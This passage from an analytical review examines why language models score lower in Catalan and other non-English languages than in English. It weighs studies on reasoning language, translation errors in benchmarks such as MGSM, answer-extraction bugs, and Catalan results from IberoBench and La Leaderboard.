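Kang and colleagues conclude that the multilingual gap comes mainly from failures of understanding. But they weight each language by the size of its gap, so the overall result depends heavily on Swahili and Telugu. They also note that failures of understanding matter less in languages with plenty of text. In German, for example, Qwen3-4B scored 88.0%, and supplying the English question raised that only to 89.6%, still well short of the English score. Catalan has close relatives and a decent supply of text, so it is probably much more like Spanish or German than Swahili.

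The method may also overstate how often models fail to understand a question. When a test question is a translation from English, supplying the English original also corrects any translation errors, so wrong answers caused by those errors are counted as failures of understanding.

The small share attributed to answering calls for even more caution. The answers in these tests are numbers, short expressions or option letters, so a model can get full marks while writing poor Swahili, or none at all. The models wrote their final responses in the language of the question less often on the harder mathematics problems. Mathematics scores would also miss two failures seen in Catalan. In the Pompeu Fabra study of prepositions, multilingual models often wrote Catalan with Spanish constructions, and Meta's WhatsApp chatbot produced usable Catalan answers and then deleted them.

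### Changing the language of the reasoning

Another way to separate reading from reasoning is to ask a question in one language and make the model reason in another. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) tried every combination of question language and reasoning language across 11 languages. Their model, s1, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained further on 1,000 English examples of long reasoning. To make it reason in a chosen language, they wrote the instructions and the opening words of its reasoning in that language.

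The test was MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that human translators translated from English. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 94.4% when both the question and the reasoning were in English. The table shows the results when the question, the reasoning or both were in another language.

| Other language | Only the question in it | Only the reasoning in it | Both in it |
|---|---|---|---|
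| Spanish | 93.6 | 95.2 | 93.6 |
| German | 90.4 | 94.4 | 89.2 |
| French | 88.4 | 94.8 | 88.0 |
| Bengali | 86.8 | 93.2 | 79.2 |
| Swahili | 59.6 | 84.0 | 44.4 |

Asking the question in Swahili lowers the score by 35 points, while reasoning in Swahili about an English question lowers it by 10. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' result, which came from a different model and method. In Spanish, neither change makes much difference.

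The French results are odd because the model reasons as well in French as in English, but scores six points lower when the question is in French. It can presumably read French if it can reason in it, so errors in the translated questions may explain part of the drop.

MGSM is easy for current models, and results on harder tests are less encouraging. Saji and colleagues compared MGSM with GPQA Diamond, 198 science questions that require expert knowledge, which they translated into Danish and five Indian languages. They tested six open models, including Qwen3 32B and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Each model answered every question at least four times in each setting, reasoning either in English or in the question's language.

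Reasoning in English was generally more accurate. On MGSM the gap was larger for languages with less text, and on GPQA Diamond it was much larger overall. The gap was smaller for Danish than for the Indian languages. This is only mildly encouraging for Catalan because, although Danish has fewer speakers than Catalan, Saji and colleagues class it as high-resource.

In the English traces, models also more often checked intermediate results, split problems into smaller goals and abandoned approaches that weren't working. This could be why English reasoning did better, but the study shows only a correlation.

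Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, measured how much performance models lose when forced to write their reasoning trace in a requested language. Their hardest questions came from AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. Instructing a model to think in a given language often failed, so they also began the trace with a sentence in that language. The table gives averages over 11 languages for two 32-billion-parameter models, first with the instruction alone and then with the added sentence.

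| Model and test | Traces in the requested language (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled-R1, school mathematics (MGSM) | 94.0 → 98.8 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Distilled-R1, science (GPQA) | 42.3 → 96.6 | 40.3 → 33.4 |
| Distilled-R1, competition mathematics (AIME) | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 |
| Skywork-OR1, school mathematics (MGSM) | 83.1 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 71.9 |
| Skywork-OR1, science (GPQA) | 32.8 → 94.7 | 53.6 → 39.8 |
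| Skywork-OR1, competition mathematics (AIME) | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 |

On average, forcing models to use a particular language reduces their correct answers only slightly on easy problems, but by about a third on the hardest. Yong and colleagues' reassuring result for Spanish may therefore hold only for easy mathematics. However, these averages include Swahili and Telugu, so the loss in Spanish or Catalan alone could be smaller.

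When Qi and colleagues asked Distilled-R1 in French to think in French about AIME questions, it used English 97% of the time. French text is abundant, so a shortage of general training text doesn't fully explain this. The model probably lacked practice at reasoning in French, because most of its reasoning examples were in English and Chinese. If so, a model could read and write Catalan well and still do worse when made to reason in it.

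Training can change which language a model reasons in. Qi and colleagues found that as few as 100 worked examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu made a smaller model much more likely to reason in that language, though its accuracy still suffered. Some developers now reward models for keeping a reasoning trace in one language, as Mistral did with Magistral, though mainly to stop them from mixing languages. In 2026, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* still found models switching out of Japanese.

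### Recalling facts and reasoning for longer

The solving step often requires a model both to recall facts and to reason from them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two abilities in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*. They trained several models with about 7 billion parameters on reasoning tasks in English, then tested them in nine other languages, including French and Italian.

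The measure is the share of questions a model gets right in English that it also gets right in the other language, corrected for guessing. If a model answers 80 four-option questions correctly in English and 70 of those correctly in Italian, the raw share is 87.5%, which the correction lowers to 83%.

One test used yes/no questions that depend on facts from Wikipedia. The models' abilities carried over to other languages much better when the prompt included those facts. The fewer facts the prompt included, the less Llama 2's abilities carried over.

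They also built puzzles that require no outside knowledge, such as adding numbers, reordering a list of words and drawing conclusions about made-up places. For seven of the nine languages, the measure was often above 90%. The exceptions were languages that a model had little proficiency in, such as Arabic and Hebrew for Llama 2. Further training in Hebrew raised the Hebrew result above 95%.

Hu and colleagues found that the models' internal activity was also more alike across languages during these puzzles than during recall. They propose that models use much of the same machinery to reason in different languages but store facts separately for each language. The models were small and are now old, and similar activity doesn't prove shared machinery. But the idea fits Sainz and colleagues' Basque results, where extra Basque text improved models' local knowledge far more than their mathematics.

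A model may get a Catalan question wrong because it learned the fact in English and can't retrieve it in Catalan, or because it never learned the fact. Translating the question into English may solve the retrieval problem, but it won't help with a question about a village festival that only Catalan websites describe.

Letting a model reason for longer has similar limits. When Yong and colleagues raised the maximum length of the reasoning trace from 500 to 8,000 tokens, the 14-billion-parameter model's average MGSM score in languages other than English rose by 9.4 points. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained only 1.8 points.

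Long reasoning traces don't necessarily narrow the gap between English and other languages. The original Qwen2.5 model scored 82.0% in English and 77.6% in Spanish, while s1 with long traces scored 92.8% and 88.4%. The gap was 4.4 points both times, but the ratio of Spanish to English errors grew from 1.2 to 1.6. The gap with English fell from 14.4 points to 7.6 in French and from 41.6 to 37.2 in Swahili.

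On a broader multilingual test, longer reasoning traces improved science and mathematics scores by 11.5 points but made medical answers slightly worse. On an English test about food customs around the world, longer reasoning clearly hurt performance. If a model hasn't learned the custom, longer reasoning gives it more chances to reach a wrong answer.

### Translating first, or thinking in English

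The two common ways to use a model's English ability on a question in another language are to translate the question and give the model only the English version, or to leave the question untranslated and let the model reason in English.

Kang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate each question and put the translation at the start of the reasoning trace, so the model still received the original. On the school-level problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's Swahili score from 29.3% to 85.3%. Its German score barely changed, from 88.0% to 88.3%, and its Spanish score fell from 93.9% to 93.3%, a drop equivalent to less than one question.

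A small classifier was then trained to detect misread questions from the model's internal state, and the model received translations of only the flagged questions. Translating just 19% of the questions raised the average score over ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0%, close to the 89.4% from translating all of them. The classifier flagged 86% of the questions in Swahili and under 4% of those in Spanish.

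A model's ability to translate from a language into English also closely predicted its mathematics score in that language, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten languages and five models. This is probably partly because models with more training in a language are better at everything in it.

On this evidence, translating into English first should help much less in Catalan than in Swahili, provided the model reads Catalan well. Some models do, such as Gemma-2 9B, which did nearly as well in Catalan as in English on the Belebele reading test. The gaps were wider in Basque, so translation could help more there.

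*Benchmarking Mathematical Reasoning in a Low-Resource Language* (Martinez-Criado, Soroa and Barnes, 2026) introduces MASEU, a set of arithmetic, algebra and logic problems in Basque. The paper examines how well models reason in Basque, and how much it helps to include English in the prompt or to pretrain further on Basque text. Some prompts ask the model to reason step by step. Others use a method called DUP, which targets the reading step by having the model identify the core question and the relevant information before solving the problem.

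That makes MASEU useful for choosing between remedies, because a developer can add English to a prompt in minutes, while more pretraining takes a lot of text and computing power. English may help, since Sainz and colleagues' adapted Llama did better at Basque school mathematics after training on English instructions than after training on Basque ones.

Translation can also introduce errors. Saji and colleagues give the example of a Hindi problem about a man with three pen pals, who each send him two letters a week, and he does the same in return. The model QwQ-32B answered correctly when it reasoned in Hindi, but when it reasoned in English it took this to mean that he sent two letters in total, and got the wrong answer.

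Mistranslation caused an estimated 77% of the wrong answers to MGSM questions in low-resource languages when the model reasoned in English, and 30% in high-resource languages. On GPQA Diamond, the share ranged from 33% to 44%. These are shares of the wrong answers, which were fairly rare in high-resource languages. The estimates are rough because GPT-4o-mini made the judgements, and it agreed with human annotators in 77% of 150 sampled cases.

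Saji and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether the English reasoning had lost or mistranslated something. The figures therefore don't show that the model would have succeeded in the original language, although Saji and colleagues interpret them that way. Often it wouldn't have. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, reasoning in Swahili about Swahili questions gave 44.4% correct answers, compared with 59.6% for reasoning in English.

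Mathematics problems lose little in translation beyond the occasional ambiguous phrase, but other requests lose more. A Catalan letter may address its reader as "tu", "vós" or "vostè", which differ in formality, but all three become "you" in English. A model that sees only the English translation can't tell which form to use in its reply.

This is a good reason to let the model reason in English while keeping the original question in the prompt. Yong and colleagues found that s1 makes use of the original wording. At least 92.5% of the sentences in its traces were entirely in English, but when it mixed languages, it mostly quoted a phrase from the question and worked out what it meant. In a Japanese problem about the fibre needed for a robe, it quoted the phrase for "half that amount" and worked through how a different wording would have changed the answer. A model that did this with "dos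 quarts de cinc" would have a fair chance of catching its own mistake.

An English trace is also a problem for users who can't read English. Qi and colleagues argue that people can use a trace to check a model's work only if they can read it, and that a correct answer with unreadable reasoning may still undermine trust. This matters most when the answer is hard to verify in other ways, as with medical or legal advice. But making the model reason in the user's language seems to reduce accuracy most on difficult questions.

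Most Catalan speakers also read Spanish, and s1 did as well on MGSM reasoning in Spanish as in English. A trace in Spanish might therefore be both accurate and readable for them, at least for easy problems, an option that Swahili speakers may not have. But people who choose to write to a chatbot in Catalan may not welcome this.

A simpler solution is to let the model reason in English and translate the trace afterwards. This doesn't change the accuracy of the answer and requires only the extra text. If the model had misread the departure time, the translated trace would show the train leaving at half past five, and a Catalan reader would notice the error at once.

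## The view that flawed tests create or hide the gap

Much of the evidence about reasoning in other languages comes from MGSM, a set of 250 translated school mathematics problems. If some of the translations are wrong, low scores may reflect faults in the test rather than in the models. Benchmark builders have since found many such faults. They have also found faults that make models look better in other languages than they are.

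### Building a multilingual test

Freda Shi and colleagues created MGSM in 2022 by having professionals translate problems from the English collection GSM8K into ten languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* that Google's PaLM-540B averaged 55% on MGSM at first, while recent models average over 90%.

Developers build many multilingual tests by choosing English questions, translating them, and having people or software check the translations. Mistakes occur at every stage, including scoring, when a program has to find the final answer in the model's response and match it to the answer key.

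Some flaws are already in the English questions. One MGSM problem says that Adrien earns 30% more than Lylah, but the answer key, $95,200, is right only if Lylah earns 30% less than Adrien. The correct answer to the problem as written is about $99,077. Another problem asks how long it takes to prepare some potatoes without saying whether to answer in minutes or seconds. Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the 250 English questions. Faults like these lower the English score too, so they don't usually create a gap.

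Translation errors in a test can create a gap in scores between languages. In one English problem, a glass costs $5, but "every second glass" costs 60% of the price. The German version applies the discount to every glass after the first. Ten glasses would cost $40 in English and $32 in German, so a model that interprets the German correctly is marked wrong. In another German question, "Tuesday" became "Thursday", though most models still inferred the intended meaning.

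Software can also introduce errors into multiple-choice questions when it translates the options separately from the question. "White" is "blanc" or "blanca" in Catalan, depending on the gender of the noun, so the correct option could be the only ungrammatical one. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) warns that translating without context causes inconsistencies and grammatical errors, particularly in lower-resource languages.

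In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) audited a larger collection of five English tests that had been machine-translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. In HellaSwag, where a model picks the best continuation of a text, 327 of the 10,042 questions had empty answer options in at least one language. In ARC, a test of school science, the solved examples in the prompts mixed easy and hard questions in every language except English, so the comparison with English is uneven even where the translations are fine.

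Having people check translated tests helps, but there is a lot to check. For *Global MMLU*, a multilingual version of a large English multiple-choice test, native speakers reviewed machine translations and edited 37% of the samples they looked at (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024). Some edits only made the text more fluent.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* that models did worse on questions with translation errors, even after controlling for faults in the English and for whether the model had answered the English version correctly. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of XNLI, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. In that analysis, inconsistent translations were associated with accuracy gaps of up to 10 points and affected lower-resource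 languages most.

### Finding the answer in the response

The program that extracts answers can also be wrong. Peter and colleagues began with the extraction program from a widely used version of MGSM on Kaggle. It looks for the word "Answer" in the relevant language, deletes any commas, takes the last number that follows, and drops zeros after a decimal point.

This works for English. But a French response may contain "2.000" for two thousand, which the program reads as 2, or "12,00" for twelve euros, which it reads as 1,200. Catalan uses dots and commas in the same way, so a Catalan test scored with this program would have the same problem.

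Google's Gemma 3 27B often used Bengali digits, which the scoring program couldn't match to the answer key. It scored 45.2% in Bengali with that program and 86.4% on the same questions with a better one.

### The MGSM gap after repair

Peter and colleagues then repaired the questions. Whenever most of the strong models failed a translated question, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again, checked that the new translation preserved the facts, and tested whether models could now solve it. If the models still failed, the team repeated the process or reworded the original question if it was ambiguous.

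The table shows the English score minus the score in each language, in percentage points, before and after fixes to both the questions and the extraction program.

| Model | French | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 → 1.2 | 5.6 → 0.8 | 2.4 → 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 → 0.8 | 5.2 → 0.0 | 3.2 → 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 → −0.4 | 4.0 → 0.4 | 5.6 → 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 → 4.0 | 6.0 → 2.4 | 13.2 → 12.0 |
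| GPT OSS 20B | 13.2 → 2.0 | 6.0 → 1.2 | 22.0 → 18.4 |

After the repairs, the gap almost disappears in every language for the three strongest models. The two smaller models also lose most of their French and Spanish gaps, but they keep nearly all of their Swahili gap, so small models really do seem to be worse at mathematics in Swahili.

French had looked like one of the hardest languages for most of these models, which made little sense given how much French text exists. For GPT-5, better answer extraction raised the French score from 80.0% to 90.0%, and correcting the questions raised it to 98.4%.

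This probably also explains why a model in Yong and colleagues' results reasoned as well in French as in English but scored six points lower when the question was in French. With the better extraction program, correcting the questions raised GPT-5's score by 8.4 points in French and 2.0 in English. The difference, 6.4 points, is close to that six-point loss.

The repair method tends to favour the models, because it targets questions that models fail and keeps changing them until models succeed. If a model failed a sound French question because its French was weak, the question could have been rewritten in easier French. The method only changes questions that most strong models fail, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

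The repaired test is also too easy to show small differences between the best models. GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English, with one mistake, and 98.4% in French, with four. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that harder tests might still show large gaps. They also note that models may have seen more of the English questions during training, which would widen a gap.

### How much of a gap is chance

Suppose a model answers 90% of sound questions correctly in both English and Catalan, but 5% of the Catalan questions are broken and it gets all of those wrong. Its Catalan score is then 0.95 × 90, or 85.5%, which is 4.5 points below its English score even though the model is equally good in both languages.

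Luck can produce a gap of that size too. If a model has a true success rate of p and answers n questions, its score typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the *standard error*. With a rate of 90% and 250 questions, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. If the English and Catalan questions were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be √2 times as large, or 2.7 points, and luck alone would produce gaps of up to about five points in either direction.

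A parallel benchmark is more precise, because only the questions with different results in the two languages count towards the gap. If a model gets b questions wrong only in Catalan and c wrong only in English, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

A model that gets 15 questions wrong only in Catalan and 4 wrong only in English has a gap of 4.4 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but bad translation could, because a broken question is broken every time anyone runs the test. A longer test doesn't fix this. With 10,000 questions, the standard error of each score falls to 0.3 points, but if 5% of the Catalan questions are broken, the false gap is still 4.5 points.

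### When a model answers differently each time

Models also answer the same question differently on different attempts, and many tests use only one attempt per question. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that this inconsistency explains most of the gap on questions about facts.

One of their questions asks when an Indian organisation called Kreeda Bharti was established, a fact from an article that exists only in the Hindi Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answers 1992 when asked in Hindi. In other languages it often gets the year wrong, but its answers cluster around 1992. If the model couldn't retrieve the fact at all in those languages, its guesses should be spread over centuries.

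In their account, a model gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Switching language usually leaves the scores in the same order but shrinks them all by some factor γ, which makes the probabilities more even. With only two possible answers, a model that picks the right one with probability p in the original language picks it in the other language with probability

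1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^γ)

If p is 90% and γ is 0.5, accuracy in the other language is 75%, 15 points lower than in the original. If the model instead answers each question 11 times and the majority answer is used, accuracy is almost 100% in the original language and 97% in the other. Voting shrinks the gap to about three points without changing the model. But if the model's most frequent answer in the other language were wrong, voting would lower its accuracy there.

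To see which happens in practice, Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from five models. One test covered facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in a single language, and the other mixed languages within a multiple-choice question. After they combined the ten answers, the models' responses matched across languages for about 90% of questions on the first test and 95% on the second. These percentages include questions where the responses matched from the start, so inconsistency may explain less of the gap than the figures suggest.

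The finding is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' proposal that models store facts separately for each language. If the fact were stored only in Hindi, it's hard to see why answers in other languages would centre on the right year. Names seem to cause much of the loss. When the researchers left names as they were in the original language, two Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of it. Names may cause less of a loss in Catalan, which shares an alphabet with English and Spanish.

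The gap is still real for users, who usually ask a question once and get one answer. But inconsistency should be easier to fix than missing knowledge. Giving DeepSeek-R1 five translations alongside each question raised the share of cases it got right in both languages from 23.7% to 35.7%. GPT-5 improved less, from 50.9% to 54.8%. The translations came from the test, so a real user would have to make them first.

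### American questions in other languages

Translated tests can also hide a gap, because translating a question doesn't change what it is about. *Global MMLU* is based on MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, including United States history, accounting and law. Singh and colleagues had annotators label 50 English questions from each subject, and the annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions about Western culture, 74% concerned the United States.

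A model can therefore do well on a Catalan translation of MMLU by knowing about America. The test barely measures whether it knows Catalan inheritance law or the history taught in Catalan schools. Leaving out local knowledge can hide a large weakness. Meta's version of Llama did much worse on trivia about Basque culture than on general trivia, and a translated English test contains almost no questions about Basque culture.

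Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models separately on the culture-bound questions and on the others. Compared with the ranking on all the labelled questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the culture-bound questions and 3.4 on the others. Culture may not be the only reason, because there were only 792 culture-bound questions against 2,058 others, so chance affects their ranking more, and more than half of them came from the humanities. The test covers 42 languages, but not Catalan, Basque, Galician or Irish.

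Translation may also help models because translated sentences can keep traces of English, such as its word order. A model trained mostly on English may find these sentences easier than ones a native speaker would write. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) examines this possibility for Chinese and notes that there is little evidence on how much it raises scores.

### Tests that require almost no writing

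Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,024 papers with tests in languages other than English in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*. About two-thirds of the papers contained only tasks such as classifying a text or choosing an answer, and 23.5% contained only tasks that require a model to write. By contrast, in a sample of people's chatbot requests in six languages, writing tasks made up 30–45% and mathematics 3–7%.

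A model that writes poor Catalan loses few or no points on multiple-choice tests and MGSM, and using harder mathematics problems doesn't solve this. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) examines the mistakes that a large Qwen3 model made on competition problems in 11 languages. Most were errors of logic or calculation, and few came from misunderstanding the question. A new model can therefore score higher in every language just because it is better at mathematics.

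Easy tests also hide differences, because scores are already close to the maximum. The best models get about 99% on the repaired MGSM in every language, and several are near 90% on older Irish tests that ask them to sort texts by topic or answer questions about a passage. Someone who looked only at those scores might conclude that the models had nearly mastered Irish.

### Which tests agree with users

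Wu and colleagues also checked whether tests rank models in the same order as people do. They ran 30 models on eight multilingual tests and compared the results with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. The table gives the range of rank correlations for some of the tests across Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian.

| Test | Lowest | Highest |
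|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| School science (ARC) | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| MMLU, machine translation | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| MMLU, *Global MMLU* translation | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Questions on passages (XQuAD) | 0.11 | 0.30 |

"The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks" concludes that translating English tests isn't enough, mainly because scores on CMMLU, a test made from real Chinese exam questions, had a correlation of 0.68 with Chinese users' preferences. The correlations for the two Chinese translations of MMLU were only 0.47 and 0.49.

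That is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. It comes from one language, and with 30 models a correlation of 0.68 has a margin of error from roughly 0.4 to above 0.8. Scores on translated MGSM and ARC also correlated more strongly with Chinese users' judgments than scores on the local test did, at 0.86 and 0.82. A test's subject seems to matter more than whether it was translated. Better translation barely helped, since *Global MMLU* was never more than 0.03 ahead of the machine translation.

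A faulty question tends to lower every model's score by about the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. This may be why MGSM has strong correlations here even though so many of its questions were faulty. The original French MGSM could therefore be a decent way to choose between models but a terrible way to measure how much worse they are in French. XQuAD, whose Catalan version was used to test GPT-3 in 2021, has the weakest correlations in the table.

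### Questions by native speakers

A native benchmark avoids translated questions. For *MultiNRC*, Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025) had native speakers write 1,055 reasoning questions in French, Spanish and Chinese. Some depend on grammar or wordplay, and others on local customs or ways of counting. One Spanish question asks for flight dates for a trip to Cancún that includes the Día de la Candelaria and two full weekends at the beach. The solver must know that the holiday falls on 2 February to work out the dates.

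The best model in the original study, o3-pro, got 49.0% right, with a margin of error of three points. By June 2026, the top score on Scale AI's *MultiNRC* leaderboard had risen to 65.2%. Neither figure measures a transfer gap, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of five leading models had failed. This filter lowered the initial scores, and no English test went through the same one.

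The researchers had their annotators translate the mathematics and culture questions into English. On the mathematics questions, models scored on average 19.1 points higher in English than in Spanish, and 12.5 points higher than in Chinese. The filter inflates such differences. For example, if a model fails half of all questions in each language, and its failures in Spanish are unrelated to those in English, then it will score 0% in Spanish and about 50% in English on the questions it failed in Spanish.

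The real bias is milder, because a question that is hard in one language is usually hard in the other. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the French questions went through the same filter, yet models scored only 1.0 point higher in English than in French on the mathematics questions and 5.0 points lower on the culture questions. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that models find the background facts needed for the mathematics questions more reliably when asked in English.

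### An exam that already exists in two languages

Irish school exams avoid several of these problems. The state publishes the papers and marking schemes for the Leaving Certificate, Ireland's final secondary school exam, in both Irish and English. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) turned the 2024 papers for 12 subjects into *IRLBench*, which has 850 questions in each language. The questions needed no translation by the researchers and suit people who live in Ireland. They require written answers, which a model judge marks as correct or incorrect using the official scheme.

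Extracting the questions was still a weak point. The exam papers are PDF files full of tables and diagrams, so the researchers used a Gemini model to pull out each question and match it to its marking scheme. People then fixed duplicated text, typing errors and missing pairs.

| Model | English (%) | Irish (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.3 | 58.4 | 12.9 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 55.8 | 20.4 |
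| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4 | 46.5 | 17.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.4 | 41.2 | 28.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 63.0 | 39.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 66.2 | 10.7 | 55.5 |

These gaps are too large for a few bad questions to explain. GPT-4.1 has the smallest gap, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 20.4 points. The judge disagreed with a native speaker on about 17% of a sample of 150 answers, which adds some uncertainty. The models tested are also well behind those now in use, and as far as the researchers knew, none of them officially supported Irish.

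Requiring written answers also showed how often the models replied in Irish to Irish questions, which a multiple-choice test would not have shown. GPT-4.1 did so 87% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Llama 4 Scout each did so less than 80% of the time.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 translate each question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back into Irish. Its score rose from 58.4% to 66.0%, and almost all of its answers were now in Irish. Over half of the gap therefore came from working directly in Irish, on questions the model could answer in English. When a specialised translation model did the translating instead of GPT-4.1, the score fell to 53.8%, so this remedy depends on good translation.

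Tran and colleagues write that students do equally well in both languages, but they infer this from the exam system working and give no grades to support it. A harder Irish version of the exam could therefore explain part of the gap, although examiners have good reason to avoid setting one.

This design would be difficult to copy for Catalan because it needs an authority that sets serious exams in both Catalan and English, and the other official language in Catalonia is Spanish. Exams in Catalan and Spanish could show whether models do worse in Catalan than in Spanish, but a comparison with English would still need translation.

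## How large the gap is in Catalan

Published gaps between English and Catalan range from zero to more than 40 points, depending on the task, the model and the scoring method. The best comparisons involve small open models from 2023 and 2024, which newer models have long overtaken. Researchers have also evaluated stronger models in Catalan, but mostly on tests with no English version.

### Reading, science and everyday reasoning

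*IberoBench* (Baucells, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) is the largest side-by-side comparison. It covers 33 models with up to 13 billion parameters and 62 tests in Catalan, Spanish, Basque, Galician and Portuguese. All the models were base models, which predict text but haven't had post-training, so each prompt included five solved examples.

Several of the Catalan tests are new professional translations from English. The translators converted feet and pounds to metres and kilos, gave the people in the questions Catalan names and corrected mistakes in the English originals. The team chose not to translate MMLU because too much of it depends on American law and history.

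The table gives the average score of three general models, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Scores are corrected for guessing, so a random guesser would get 0. A dash means that IberoBench has no such test in that language.

| Test | English | Spanish | Catalan | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer in a passage (XQuAD) | 82.4 | 76.3 | 75.8 | – |
| Multiple-choice reading (Belebele) | 80.9 | 71.4 | 69.6 | 38.1 |
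| Easier school science (ARC) | 78.7 | – | 58.6 | – |
| Harder school science (ARC) | 40.4 | – | 24.0 | – |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 86.7 | 61.2 | 50.9 | 12.3 |
| Choosing a story's ending (XStoryCloze) | 65.6 | 45.6 | 43.2 | 11.2 |
| Practical know-how (PIQA) | 61.8 | – | 32.0 | 10.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | 26.8 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 8.4 |
| Recognising paraphrases (PAWS) | 34.2 | 30.3 | 35.4 | – |

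After correction for guessing, the models score about 7 points lower in Catalan when they look for an answer in a passage, 30 lower on practical know-how and 36 lower on cause and effect. The correction exaggerates this contrast because it doubles any gap on a test with two options. In raw percentage points, the gaps are 18 for cause and effect, 15 for practical know-how, 11 for story endings, and 9 and 7 for the two reading tests.

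Some of the remaining contrast probably comes from how multiple-choice tests score base models. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as its choice, instead of having the model write an answer. In the everyday reasoning tests, the options are whole phrases or sentences, so a model can miss the right one because the Catalan wording is unfamiliar, even if it has the knowledge the question tests, such as what happens when someone drops a glass.

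CataLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training on 331 million tokens of Catalan, fits this explanation. It scored higher than the original Llama on all three everyday reasoning tests, including 35.8 to 30.7 on practical know-how. But it did worse at science and reading, and it averaged 34.4 over 27 Catalan tests, compared with 37.9 for the original.

Spanish has about 32 times as much web text as Catalan, yet these models did only a point or two better in Spanish than in Catalan on reading and story endings. Most of the gap therefore seems to be between English and other languages in general, with little of it specific to Catalan. The exception is cause and effect, where Spanish was 10 points ahead. In Basque, by contrast, Mistral 7B barely beat random guessing on cause and effect and on story endings.

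The English scores are an imperfect baseline. As with MGSM, the English questions may have been in the models' training data, which would make the gap look too large. The corrections to the Catalan questions make it look too small, since the English originals still contain the errors. The two versions of the cause-and-effect test also seem to differ in length, because the English scores are consistent with 100 questions and the Catalan scores with 500.

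On another test, about social situations, all three models scored at chance level in English but between 19 and 20 in Catalan. Gemma and Llama had the same English score, −1.71. A fault in the English set-up is a much more likely explanation than the models being better at Catalan.

Newer models of similar size have a slightly smaller reading gap. On Belebele, Gemma 7B scored 7.8 raw points lower in Catalan than in English, and its successor, Gemma-2 9B, scored 5.2 points lower in the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's tests. Llama's gap barely changed, from 7.2 points in version 3 to 6.8 in version 3.1.

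### Averages over many tests

Two other collections have Catalan results for many models, but neither can show how much worse the models do in Catalan than in English. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 open models on 66 datasets in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Native speakers wrote or checked every dataset, and 55% of the datasets were created in the language they test. The table shows average scores for some of the best models, not corrected for guessing.

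| Model | Spanish | Catalan | Basque | Galician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 57.2 | 59.6 | 53.8 | 48.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B, after post-training | 61.7 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 46.5 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 55.0 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after post-training | 59.0 | 57.0 | 49.9 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, after post-training | 64.1 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| Salamandra 7B | 52.2 | 54.1 | 45.8 | 39.9 |

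The averages aren't comparable between languages because they come from different sets of datasets. Catalan has 18 datasets and Galician only 9, on partly different tasks. Gemma-2 9B has a higher average in Basque than in Galician, but on Belebele, which has the same questions in both languages, it scored more than five points higher in Galician.

Size was a poor guide for choosing a small model to run in Catalan in 2025. The six models scored within six points of each other in Catalan, and the one with 32 billion parameters did no better than those a quarter of its size, although it led in Spanish. Grandury and colleagues ran it in a compressed form, which may have lowered its scores.

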